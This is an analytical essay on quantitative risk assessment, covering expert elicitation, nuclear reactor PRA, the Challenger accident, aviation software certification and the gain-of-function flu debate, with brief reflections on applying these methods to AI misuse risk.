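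People soon repeated the figures without their qualifications. Fox News ran the combined figure in a headline, *Study 50 percent chance of WMD attack*. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory, quotes a 2005 paper in which Pinker described the nuclear estimate as the chance of an attack on the United States, although the original question was about an attack "somewhere in the world". Using numbers didn't prevent misreading here, but anyone who checks the original question can see the mistake.

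Neither period brought a nuclear attack, a large biological attack or a radiological attack on a major part of a city. In December 2009 the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked that the world had "somehow managed to avoid worst cases". Chemical attacks did occur, however. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, and a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013. Whether the five-year forecast came true depends on whether the chlorine bombs count as a major chemical attack, but the sarin attack was a major one and fell within the ten-year period.

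If the experts' average ten-year estimates for nuclear, biological and radiological attacks had been right, and the three risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would have been about 29%. The fact that none occurred is therefore only weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. A better test would be to compare individual experts' answers across all the questions. Lugar had promised not to attribute the answers, so nobody outside the survey can tell whether those who gave the highest odds of a nuclear attack were also wrong on the other questions.

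### Experts on AI and biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) is the largest survey of this kind on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how this chance would change if language models gained certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

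The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year as a baseline, and at 1.5% if models had several specified abilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Leading models now outscore expert virologists on such a test, so part of this condition may already be met.

The institute separated the baseline from the conditional estimate, so it could calculate the added risk, which was not possible with Lugar's questions. The difference of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. But the two medians may come from different experts, so the difference may not match any one expert's view. An expert might also expect a world with such capable models to be more dangerous for other reasons, in which case AI would not cause the whole increase.

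The outcome in 2028 will be almost no evidence of who was right, because a year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the baseline estimate and 98.5% under the higher one.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The superforecasters were more accurate, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. This finding is a reason to include good general forecasters on a panel, but it comes from one trial, and skill at predicting that trial's results may not extend to predicting epidemics.

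After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They also thought the likelihood of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, so they evidently saw laboratory skill as just one of the obstacles.

The forecasters' estimates of the risk also moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This may be because the new evidence settled some of their disagreements, or because they didn't want to be far from the group. The institute could have separated these explanations by showing some forecasters only the results and others only the forecasts.

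### How structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation tries to get the benefit of discussion without the pressure to conform. One widely used procedure is the IDEA protocol, which ecologists and statisticians developed in Australia. The name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate.
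2. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names. The experts discuss why they differ, what evidence each has used and whether they have understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The facilitator combines these, usually by taking the average.

This order would have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board at once, because the members would have seen answers from 20% to 80% before they discussed any wording. Private answers also stop a senior member from influencing everyone else by speaking first.

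In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the procedure with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved the estimates further. The study compared people's later answers with their own first answers, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice.

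The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned people to teams and to a one-hour training course. Friedman and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.136 for trained people in teams and 0.189 for untrained people working alone. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from that of training, but an organisation can easily provide both.

Averaging gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that instead weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true value about that often and, among those, to the ones with narrower ranges.

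Suppose two security experts answer ten questions about last year's online fraud, giving ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value. Nine of the first expert's wide ranges contain it, but only four of the second expert's narrow ranges do. If each of the second expert's ranges really had a 90% chance of being right, a score of four or lower would happen about once in 7,000 such tests. Cooke's method would give this expert little or no weight, however eminent they are.

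Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and measured performance on the rest. Weighting beat a simple average in 26 of the studies on a score that combines reliability and narrowness. It did better because it gave narrower ranges; the simple average was somewhat more reliable on the new questions. An assessor might reasonably prefer the simple average for a catastrophic risk, where leaving out the true value could be seriously harmful. The evaluation was not independent, because Cooke developed the method, but the Good Judgment Project won its tournament with a formula that similarly gave more weight to people with better records.

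Neither Cooke's method nor discussion removes the main difficulty with AI misuse, which is that experts may have to assess attacks that have never happened. Cooke's method depends on test questions that resemble the real one, and an expert who estimates last year's fraud well may know nothing about such attacks. Discussion can't help if all the participants share the same mistaken assumption.

### Numbers that cannot be scored for decades

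The forecasting tournament shows that people can assign meaningful probabilities to unique political events a few months away. Many people doubt that this is possible for any unique event, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. No comparable record exists for an epidemic with a yearly chance of 0.3%, and a panel's figure for one is best understood as a statement of what its members believe.

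Such a statement can still be checked for consistency. Experts who think an attack has a 10% chance in five years should give about 19% for ten years if they expect the danger to stay the same. The median ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack in Lugar's survey was 20%. For a radiological attack, 25% in five years would imply 44% in ten, and the median answer was 40%. The experts' answers were therefore reasonably consistent, but this does not show that they were accurate.

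When experts give numerical estimates, a company can also tell whether their disagreement would change its decision. Suppose it would add a safeguard for any yearly risk above 0.1%. If the estimates run from 0.3% to 3%, it can add the safeguard without waiting for the experts to agree, because every estimate is above the threshold. They would need to resolve their disagreement first if the estimates ran from 0.01% to 1%.

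The evidence doesn't support treating 0.3% as different from 0.4%. A panel would do better to report a range, print it next to the verbal estimate, and publish the individual estimates with the exact question members were asked. It could also ask its members to predict events in the next year or two, such as trial results or the number of reported attacks, and record who is right. That record would give later assessors a better reason than job titles to trust some members, though it wouldn't prove their estimates of a catastrophe correct.

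## The record of quantitative assessment in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation

Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened, just as a panel assessing the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic must. Pumps, valves and generators failed often enough that the engineers could measure their failure rates and use them to calculate the probability of a meltdown.

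### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

Regulators had previously relied on a list of "credible" accidents, such as the break of a large pipe. Designers had to show that a reactor could survive each one, but nobody calculated how likely it was. Early attempts to calculate such odds had gone badly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history of the subject, describes a contractor's estimate from the 1960s that put the yearly chance of a catastrophe between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, recognised that the figures were useless.

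In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen's plan depended on more powerful computers, more operating data and a technique called the fault tree. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant.

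Rasmussen's team began with event trees, which start with one failure and branch each time a safety system either works or doesn't. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The emergency cooling system needs electric power, which fails 0.2% of the time. Even with power, the cooling fails 1% of the time. If the core melts, the containment building leaks badly in 10% of cases with power and 50% without it, because the systems that protect the building also need power. The 0.2% comes from a worked example in the study, and the other figures are invented.

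| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Times per billion reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling work, core survives | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.99 | 98,802 |
| Power works, cooling fails, building holds | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 898 |
| Power works, cooling fails, building leaks | 0.0001 × 0.998 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 100 |
| Power fails, building holds | 0.0001 × 0.002 × 0.5 | 100 |
| Power fails, building leaks | 0.0001 × 0.002 × 0.5 | 100 |

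The core would melt about 1,200 times in a billion reactor-years, and 200 of those accidents would release a lot of radioactivity. Power failures would cause only a sixth of the meltdowns but half of the large releases, because half of the meltdowns they cause lead to a large release, compared with 10% of the others. An analyst who applied the 10% rate to every meltdown would estimate only 120 large releases.

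A fault tree supplies the 0.2%. It starts with a failure and works backwards through its possible causes. The safety systems need alternating current to run the pumps and direct current for the controls that switch them on. Losing either is enough, so the analyst joins the two causes with an "OR gate" and adds their probabilities: 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. (The exact sum is very slightly smaller, because both could fail at once.)

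Few plants have ever lost all alternating current, so the analyst estimates the probability of that loss from its causes. The plant loses all alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail. This is an "AND gate", so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If the grid is down 2% of the time and the generators fail 5% of the time, the result is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The analyst keeps breaking down each cause until reaching events with known failure rates, such as a valve sticking or a technician forgetting to reopen it.

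Like the first calculation for the five-step attack, this one assumes independence. If half of the storms or floods that cut off the grid also disable the generators, the plant loses alternating current at least 1% of the time, ten times as often as calculated. Rasmussen's team knew this and spent much of its effort looking for such common causes.

The Reactor Safety Study took three years and about $4 million. The team combined possible releases with weather and population data in 140,000 ways, and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. They estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. In the worst case they calculated, which had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year, 3,300 people would die soon after the accident. According to the executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people.

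### The review of 1978 and Three Mile Island

Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, complained that the Reactor Safety Study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In September 1978 they reported that they couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that it had greatly understated their uncertainty. They blamed thin data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause. Bartel adds that they found the assumptions about evacuation too optimistic and the treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error inadequate.

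The reviewers nevertheless praised the method, calling event trees and fault trees the best tools available when there were adequate data. They most harshly criticized the executive summary, which they considered a poor description of the study and more reassuring than its contents justified.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings in a policy statement, which an NRC lawyer, not the physicist Lewis, later forwarded to a licensing board (Lewis, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and declared the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. Newspapers mostly reported the withdrawal, but the NRC also supported wider use of PRA in regulation and told its staff to keep using the parts of the study based on good data.

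Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump failed, a relief valve opened and then stuck, and an indicator misled the operators into thinking it had closed. Cooling water drained through the open valve. Designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks like this one contributed more to the risk. The team had also drawn attention to the complete loss of power at a plant, a danger for which the NRC didn't issue a rule until 1988.

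The Reactor Safety Study did not predict the accident at Three Mile Island, and one meltdown was too little evidence to confirm its estimate of a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. It did correctly rank different accidents by importance. An error that affects every path through the fault and event trees can make the total badly wrong without changing that ranking, so an estimate can be useful for deciding which part to fix even if it is unreliable for judging whether reactors are safe enough.

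### Safety goals and small changes

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. For everyday use, the NRC translates these goals into plant limits of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and one large release per million reactor-years.

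The NRC also uses PRA to judge changes. If a plant's owner wants to repair a pump while the reactor is running, analysts calculate the risk of core damage with and without the change. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that the NRC treats an increase of up to one in a million per reactor-year as small. They consider the difference between the two results more trustworthy than either total, because both come from the same model. If the model leaves out earthquakes, for example, both totals are too low, but the difference is still correct as long as the pump doesn't affect the risk from earthquakes.

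A nuclear plant must also keep its safety margins and several layers of defence, whatever probability its probabilistic risk assessment gives.

### What the accidents can show

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight reactors that suffered core damage in that time, including three at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011.

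| Basis | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years |
| Recent PRAs of US plants | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Manufacturers' figures for three newer designs | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million |
| World record to 2012, as counted by Raju | 1 in 1,900 |
| US record, one accident | 1 in 3,840 |

Raju tested the manufacturers' figures against the historical record. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, the expected number of accidents worldwide by 2012 would be about 0.0015, and the chance of seeing eight would be negligible. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the accidents happened in older reactors and the figures describe new ones. Raju therefore repeated the calculation assuming that safety had improved exponentially over time, and still couldn't reconcile the figures with the record. Raju also suspects that the industry itself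 doesn't believe the figures, based on how it negotiates over liability for accidents.

The figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year fits the record better. It implies 0.76 accidents worldwide, which would still make eight extremely unlikely, but Rasmussen's team studied only American plants. Over the 3,840 reactor-years of US experience that Siu and colleagues count, it implies 0.19 accidents and about a 17% chance of at least one, so a single meltdown is not very surprising. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would fit the US record somewhat better, but one accident is too little evidence to choose between the two rates. Siu and colleagues give an interval of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 for the US rate.

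The count is also open to dispute. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima accidents, and in one of the French cases only 50 kilograms of fuel melted. After Fukushima, researchers using the same history estimated the worldwide rate at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. Rose and Sweeting put it at 1 in 3,704 and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents.

The NRC doesn't base decisions on such figures. Siu and colleagues object that they are calculated as if a 1980s Soviet reactor and a modern American one were interchangeable, although PRAs find that risk differs by more than a factor of ten even between American plants. This is a fair objection to using the world average for any one plant, but a weaker defence of the very low estimates, because plants also differ in ways that analysts overlook. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators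 at once. Raju calculates that if each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

### The space shuttle

NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s but, as Bartel recounts, began to give them up because the resulting numbers were so uncertain, at about the time the nuclear industry adopted them. For the shuttle, NASA relied mainly on a qualitative method. Engineers went through the vehicle part by part, asked how each could fail and what would happen, and put the most dangerous parts on a Critical Items List. The top category was for parts with no backup whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

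In 1982 NASA moved the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets into this category. It then waived the requirement for a backup and kept flying. The list contained hundreds of critical items but gave no probabilities, so it didn't show that the O-rings were far more likely to fail than most of the others.

On 28 January 1986 an O-ring leaked and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven crew members. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked NASA staff how likely they had thought they were to lose the shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, up to about 1 in 100, and management gave the lower ones, down to 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also noted that about 1 in 25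 earlier rockets had failed, and said that special care might reduce the failure rate to 1 in 100.

NASA had a numerical risk estimate before the accident, but it was worse than the list. Management based it on their confidence that a vehicle carrying people had to be reliable, rather than calculating it from failure data.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for a delay because of the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that managers asked him to quantify the concern, and that there were no data to do so. Some useful data did exist. The commission that investigated the accident found O-ring damage on all four earlier flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used these records to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic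 O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature that morning, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. They had the great advantage of knowing which part to examine, but their calculation needed only information NASA already had before the launch.

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used a modern PRA to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. They put the risk at about 1 in 10 per flight, falling to about 1 in 90 for the last flights. The first 24 flights all returned, which is unlikely but possible at a risk of 1 in 10 (an 8% chance). NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The PRA is realistic partly because the analysts could include the faults that had caused those two accidents.

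### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators require each possible catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. They derived the figure from accident statistics. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one serious accident from faulty systems per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, an arbitrary round number, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

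Manufacturers can use fault trees to show that hydraulic pumps and electrical circuits meet the limit. They can't do this for software, which doesn't wear out. It fails when the aircraft meets a situation that exposes a mistake present in the program from the start. Regulators therefore control how manufacturers write and check the software, with stricter requirements where a failure would have worse consequences. DO-178C, the standard most manufacturers follow, has five levels of strictness.

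| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour for the system | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

Level A, for example, requires programmers to trace the code back to written requirements and test every condition that can change a decision in the program. The level describes the work done, so software that meets all 71 objectives isn't credited with a failure rate of one in a billion, or any other rate.

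The system depends on someone rating the effect of a failure correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Before the careful programming began, Boeing wrongly rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic. This qualitative judgement relied on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that incorrect assumptions about the pilots' response had contributed to the first crash.

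### Why testing cannot prove the figure

In 1993, Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that such software can't be run for long enough to measure its failure rate. Suppose a flight-control program has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it will run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testers who run ten copies at once should expect to wait 114,000 years for a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

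A long enough run without failures would also be evidence of a low failure rate, but the run would have to be impractically long. Under the 3/*N* rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion per hour. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to accumulate those hours.

One of three methods Butler and Finelli considered for estimating a program's reliability is to extrapolate from how quickly it improves as programmers remove its bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But the later bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

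Another possibility is faster testing, which works for programs that receive few inputs in normal use. If a program makes one decision a month and testers can check ten a second, they can cover more than a million years of use in 16 days. A flight-control program already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way would save little time.

When separate teams write three versions of a program and the majority decides the output, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson tested for independence by collecting 27 versions of one program and giving each the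 same million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because different programmers find the same things difficult.

Butler and Finelli argue that nobody could find out whether better programs fail independently. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicted, a hundred-year test would probably show no joint failures. They concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding targets or give up on showing by experiment that the targets are met. Aviation regulators have in effect done the latter for software.

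Other specialists differ slightly on which software can be measured for reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest", so less critical programs may still be measurable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes one case where measurement is possible and warns that a manufacturer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. Both positions are consistent with Butler and Finelli's argument, which applies to extremely small failure rates.

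### Calculated risks and fixed requirements

None of these industries relies on probabilities alone. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Touzet and colleagues call such requirements deterministic, because a design either meets them or fails. They found both deterministic requirements and probabilistic methods in all five industries they reviewed.

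| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plant survives a set list of accidents | PRA of thousands of accident paths |
| Aviation | Aircraft climbs after an engine failure | Likelihood and severity ratings for hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores, checks for unsafe interactions | Simulated financial losses |
| Finance | Bank survives a specified recession | Estimates of the loss on a very bad day |
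| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight | New hazards only, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The submarine programme is an exception to the enthusiasm for numerical risk estimates. Its officials don't accept probabilities as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them. They want measurements, test results and records of where the materials came from.

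Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs the same mixture, with firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. The cybersecurity row is a weak part of their case, because a severity score doesn't guarantee anything. Comparing five industries also can't establish which half of the mixture made them safer. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give such guarantees for current AI models, so they call for research into systems whose safety developers could prove.

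### Do the same conditions hold for AI research?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was most useful where engineers knew a system's parts, had data on how often those parts failed, could define the system's boundaries, and answered to an independent regulator. AI research meets these conditions only in some areas.

Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves separately. Touzet and colleagues point out that a language model has no such parts, because training adjusts all its weights together. The systems around the model are more like a reactor. A company that keeps a model's weights secret has servers, passwords, alarms and staff with access, and its engineers could draw a fault tree for the ways a thief might copy the weights. They could do the same for the filters that block dangerous requests, provided they allowed for the possibility that one trick defeats several filters.

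Failure data exist for some of these parts. A filter resembles Butler and Finelli's slow program, since testers can try millions of requests in the time it might take a dangerous one to arrive. By the 3/*N* rule, three million tests without a failure would put the upper bound on its failure rate at one in a million, but a deliberate attacker will look for requests unlike those tested. Developers also replace their models every few months, while a valve design can stay in service for decades. There are hardly any data on the later steps, such as whether someone who gets a dangerous answer goes on to cause harm.

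Rasmussen's team could set a boundary on its analysis because a reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. Every serious accident had to involve melting fuel, which made a list of thousands of paths manageable, even if the team couldn't prove the list was complete. Dual-use research has no such common event. Someone can combine a published method with a model that didn't exist when the research was assessed, and there is no boundary for weights that anyone can download. An assessor can still set one by asking a narrower question, such as whether outsiders could steal the weights this year. The answer would be more reliable than an estimate of the total risk, but it would leave out most of what people worry about.

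The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 because of that conflict. Even then, exposing the weaknesses of the Reactor Safety Study took a congressman's complaint and a year's work by outside experts. NASA didn't need a regulator's approval to launch, so its managers never had to defend the figure of 1 in 100,000 to anyone who could ground the shuttle. AI companies mostly assess their own models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some of these models and publishes findings the companies may not like, but it can't refuse a licence.

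## The record of quantitative assessment for pathogens and terrorism

Research on dangerous viruses and planning against terrorism have more in common with AI misuse than reactors and airliners do, because attackers can learn from published work and choose how to use it, and analysts have few past attacks to study. Some analysts have still tried to calculate the risks.

### Two calculations for the same experiments

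In late 2011 scientists submitted two papers on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. They had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which biologists use as a model for flu in humans. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts how a US biosecurity advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out some details. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same with the other.

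In 2014 several government laboratories admitted to mishandling dangerous samples, and that October the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make certain viruses more harmful or more transmissible. One group of scientists wanted a quantitative risk assessment before anyone continued such work. A rival group, including the leaders of both ferret studies, replied that risks and benefits were "difficult to assess accurately".

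In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) thought qualitative arguments had failed to resolve the debate over such research, and they calculated the risk that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. US laboratories had reported four staff infections at the relevant safety level in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In published models, the chance that one such infection would spread around the world ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying these figures gives each laboratory a yearly chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of starting a pandemic.

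They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. That comes to between about 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The article originally gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which doesn't match its own inputs. On average, a year of this work in one laboratory would therefore cause between about 1,700 and 1.6 million deaths.

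Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam had done one of the two studies, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million per laboratory. The table shows what accounts for the difference.

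| Fouchier's change to the calculation | Lowers the risk by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (there were none) and counts by worker, with ten workers in the laboratory | 14 |
| Assumes that sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs reduce infections | 10 |
| Adds vaccination, at 65% effectiveness | 3 |
| Adds antiviral drugs after any exposure, at 80% effectiveness | 5 |
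| Assumes that a vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 |
| Adds quarantine, so that the worker meets one person at most instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well between people | 2 |

Part of the gap exists because Fouchier was describing one unusually careful laboratory, while Lipsitch and Inglesby were describing an average one. Lipsitch and Inglesby had said that their figure might be too high for laboratories with extra precautions, but also that it might be too low, since their 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels.

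### Where the two sides disagreed

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed almost every row of the table. Fouchier had treated a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years as a risk of less than 1 in 2,044. The 3/*N* rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had started with. They called the tenfold reduction for cabinets and training arbitrary, and Fouchier had admitted that nobody knew the true figure. They pointed out that many workers in the original record had already received vaccines and drugs, so Fouchier had counted those benefits twice. They estimated from clinical studies that a vaccinated and treated worker would be five to eight times less infectious, rather than a hundred times.

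Their most important objection is that drugs and quarantine work only if someone notices the exposure. When someone does, the two precautions together reduce the risk 500-fold, by Fouchier's figures. But if 10% of exposures go unnoticed, the risk from those is not reduced at all, and the average reduction is slightly less than tenfold. Stricter quarantine could not raise it above tenfold. Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which is the same mistake as assuming that the steps of an attack are.

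Lipsitch and Inglesby supported this with three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which staff sent material to other laboratories in the false belief that it was harmless or free of a dangerous flu strain. Even the best equipment in the first laboratory can't protect people in the second, who don't know they need protection.

They also argued that Fouchier could not lower his estimate of the risk without lowering the benefit. If viruses adapted to ferrets are usually harmless to people, the experiments are a poor guide to which natural viruses might start a pandemic. If a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall only fourfold, but at least three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false. Fouchier argued that the ferret model remained useful for basic questions, provided that scientists validated the results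 before applying them to people.

A risk can be serious even at a very low probability if the possible harm is large enough. Klotz (2015), in *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, complained that Fouchier had never addressed a calculation of expected deaths that used Fouchier's own low infection rate. One infection in a million years means an average of 14 deaths a year if 10% of infections start a pandemic and each pandemic kills 140 million people. Fouchier would reject the 10%, but the dispute is then about how well quarantine and detection work.

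Even after these calculations, Fouchier concluded that it was acceptable to restart the research, while Lipsitch and Inglesby still thought the risk exceptionally high. But readers could now see, as they could not from verdicts of "safe" and "too dangerous" alone, that much of the disagreement depended on how often laboratories fail to notice an exposure, which researchers can study.

Fouchier's final figure is not very informative, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave about collider safety. If there is a 1% chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right for Rotterdam, the yearly risk is at least one in a million, which is more than 30,000 times the upper limit Fouchier calculated.

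Neither side calculated the risk of deliberate misuse. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted experts to consider whether someone might use the published papers to recreate a virus and release it. They noted that this includes future attackers as well as present ones, because published knowledge stays available.

### What Gryphon calculated and what it left in words

Both sides expected a government study to produce better figures. The National Institutes of Health had commissioned it from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, and had also commissioned a separate ethical analysis, according to a report by the advisory board that had reviewed the ferret papers (NSABB, 2016). Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results in January 2016.

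| Part of the study | Method | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | Fault trees, Monte Carlo simulation and outbreak models | Change in risk compared with unmodified viruses |
| Hostile acts at a laboratory | A list of plausible acts, then the same outbreak models | How often an act must happen to match the risk from accidents |
| Misuse of published information | Questions about usefulness, prior publication and possible attackers | Whether any added risk remains |

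*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2016) divided an accidental pandemic into three steps: someone becomes infected outside containment, the outbreak escapes local control, and it spreads around the world. It used fault trees for the first step and models of disease spread for the other two. Where published data were lacking, it used interviews with laboratory staff, who were asked questions such as how often they did an experiment and how many animals they infected. Their answers were turned into ranges for the simulation.

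Gryphon reported relative risks. For example, workers handling pandemic flu under strict conditions were about a tenth as likely to become infected as workers handling seasonal flu under looser ones (range 0.07 to 0.15). As with reactor models, such comparisons are easier to defend than totals, but they couldn't show whether Fouchier or Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated the total better. Casagrande also thought it was impossible to calculate how much more a virus would spread between people from how much more it spread between ferrets, so one of the main inputs in that dispute remained unknown.

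For hostile acts, the analysts reviewed past incidents and the security of high-containment laboratories, and listed plausible threats, such as an insider stealing a sample. They then ran the outbreak models for these acts. They calculated a break-even rate, which is how often an act would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents, but didn't estimate how often such acts would happen.

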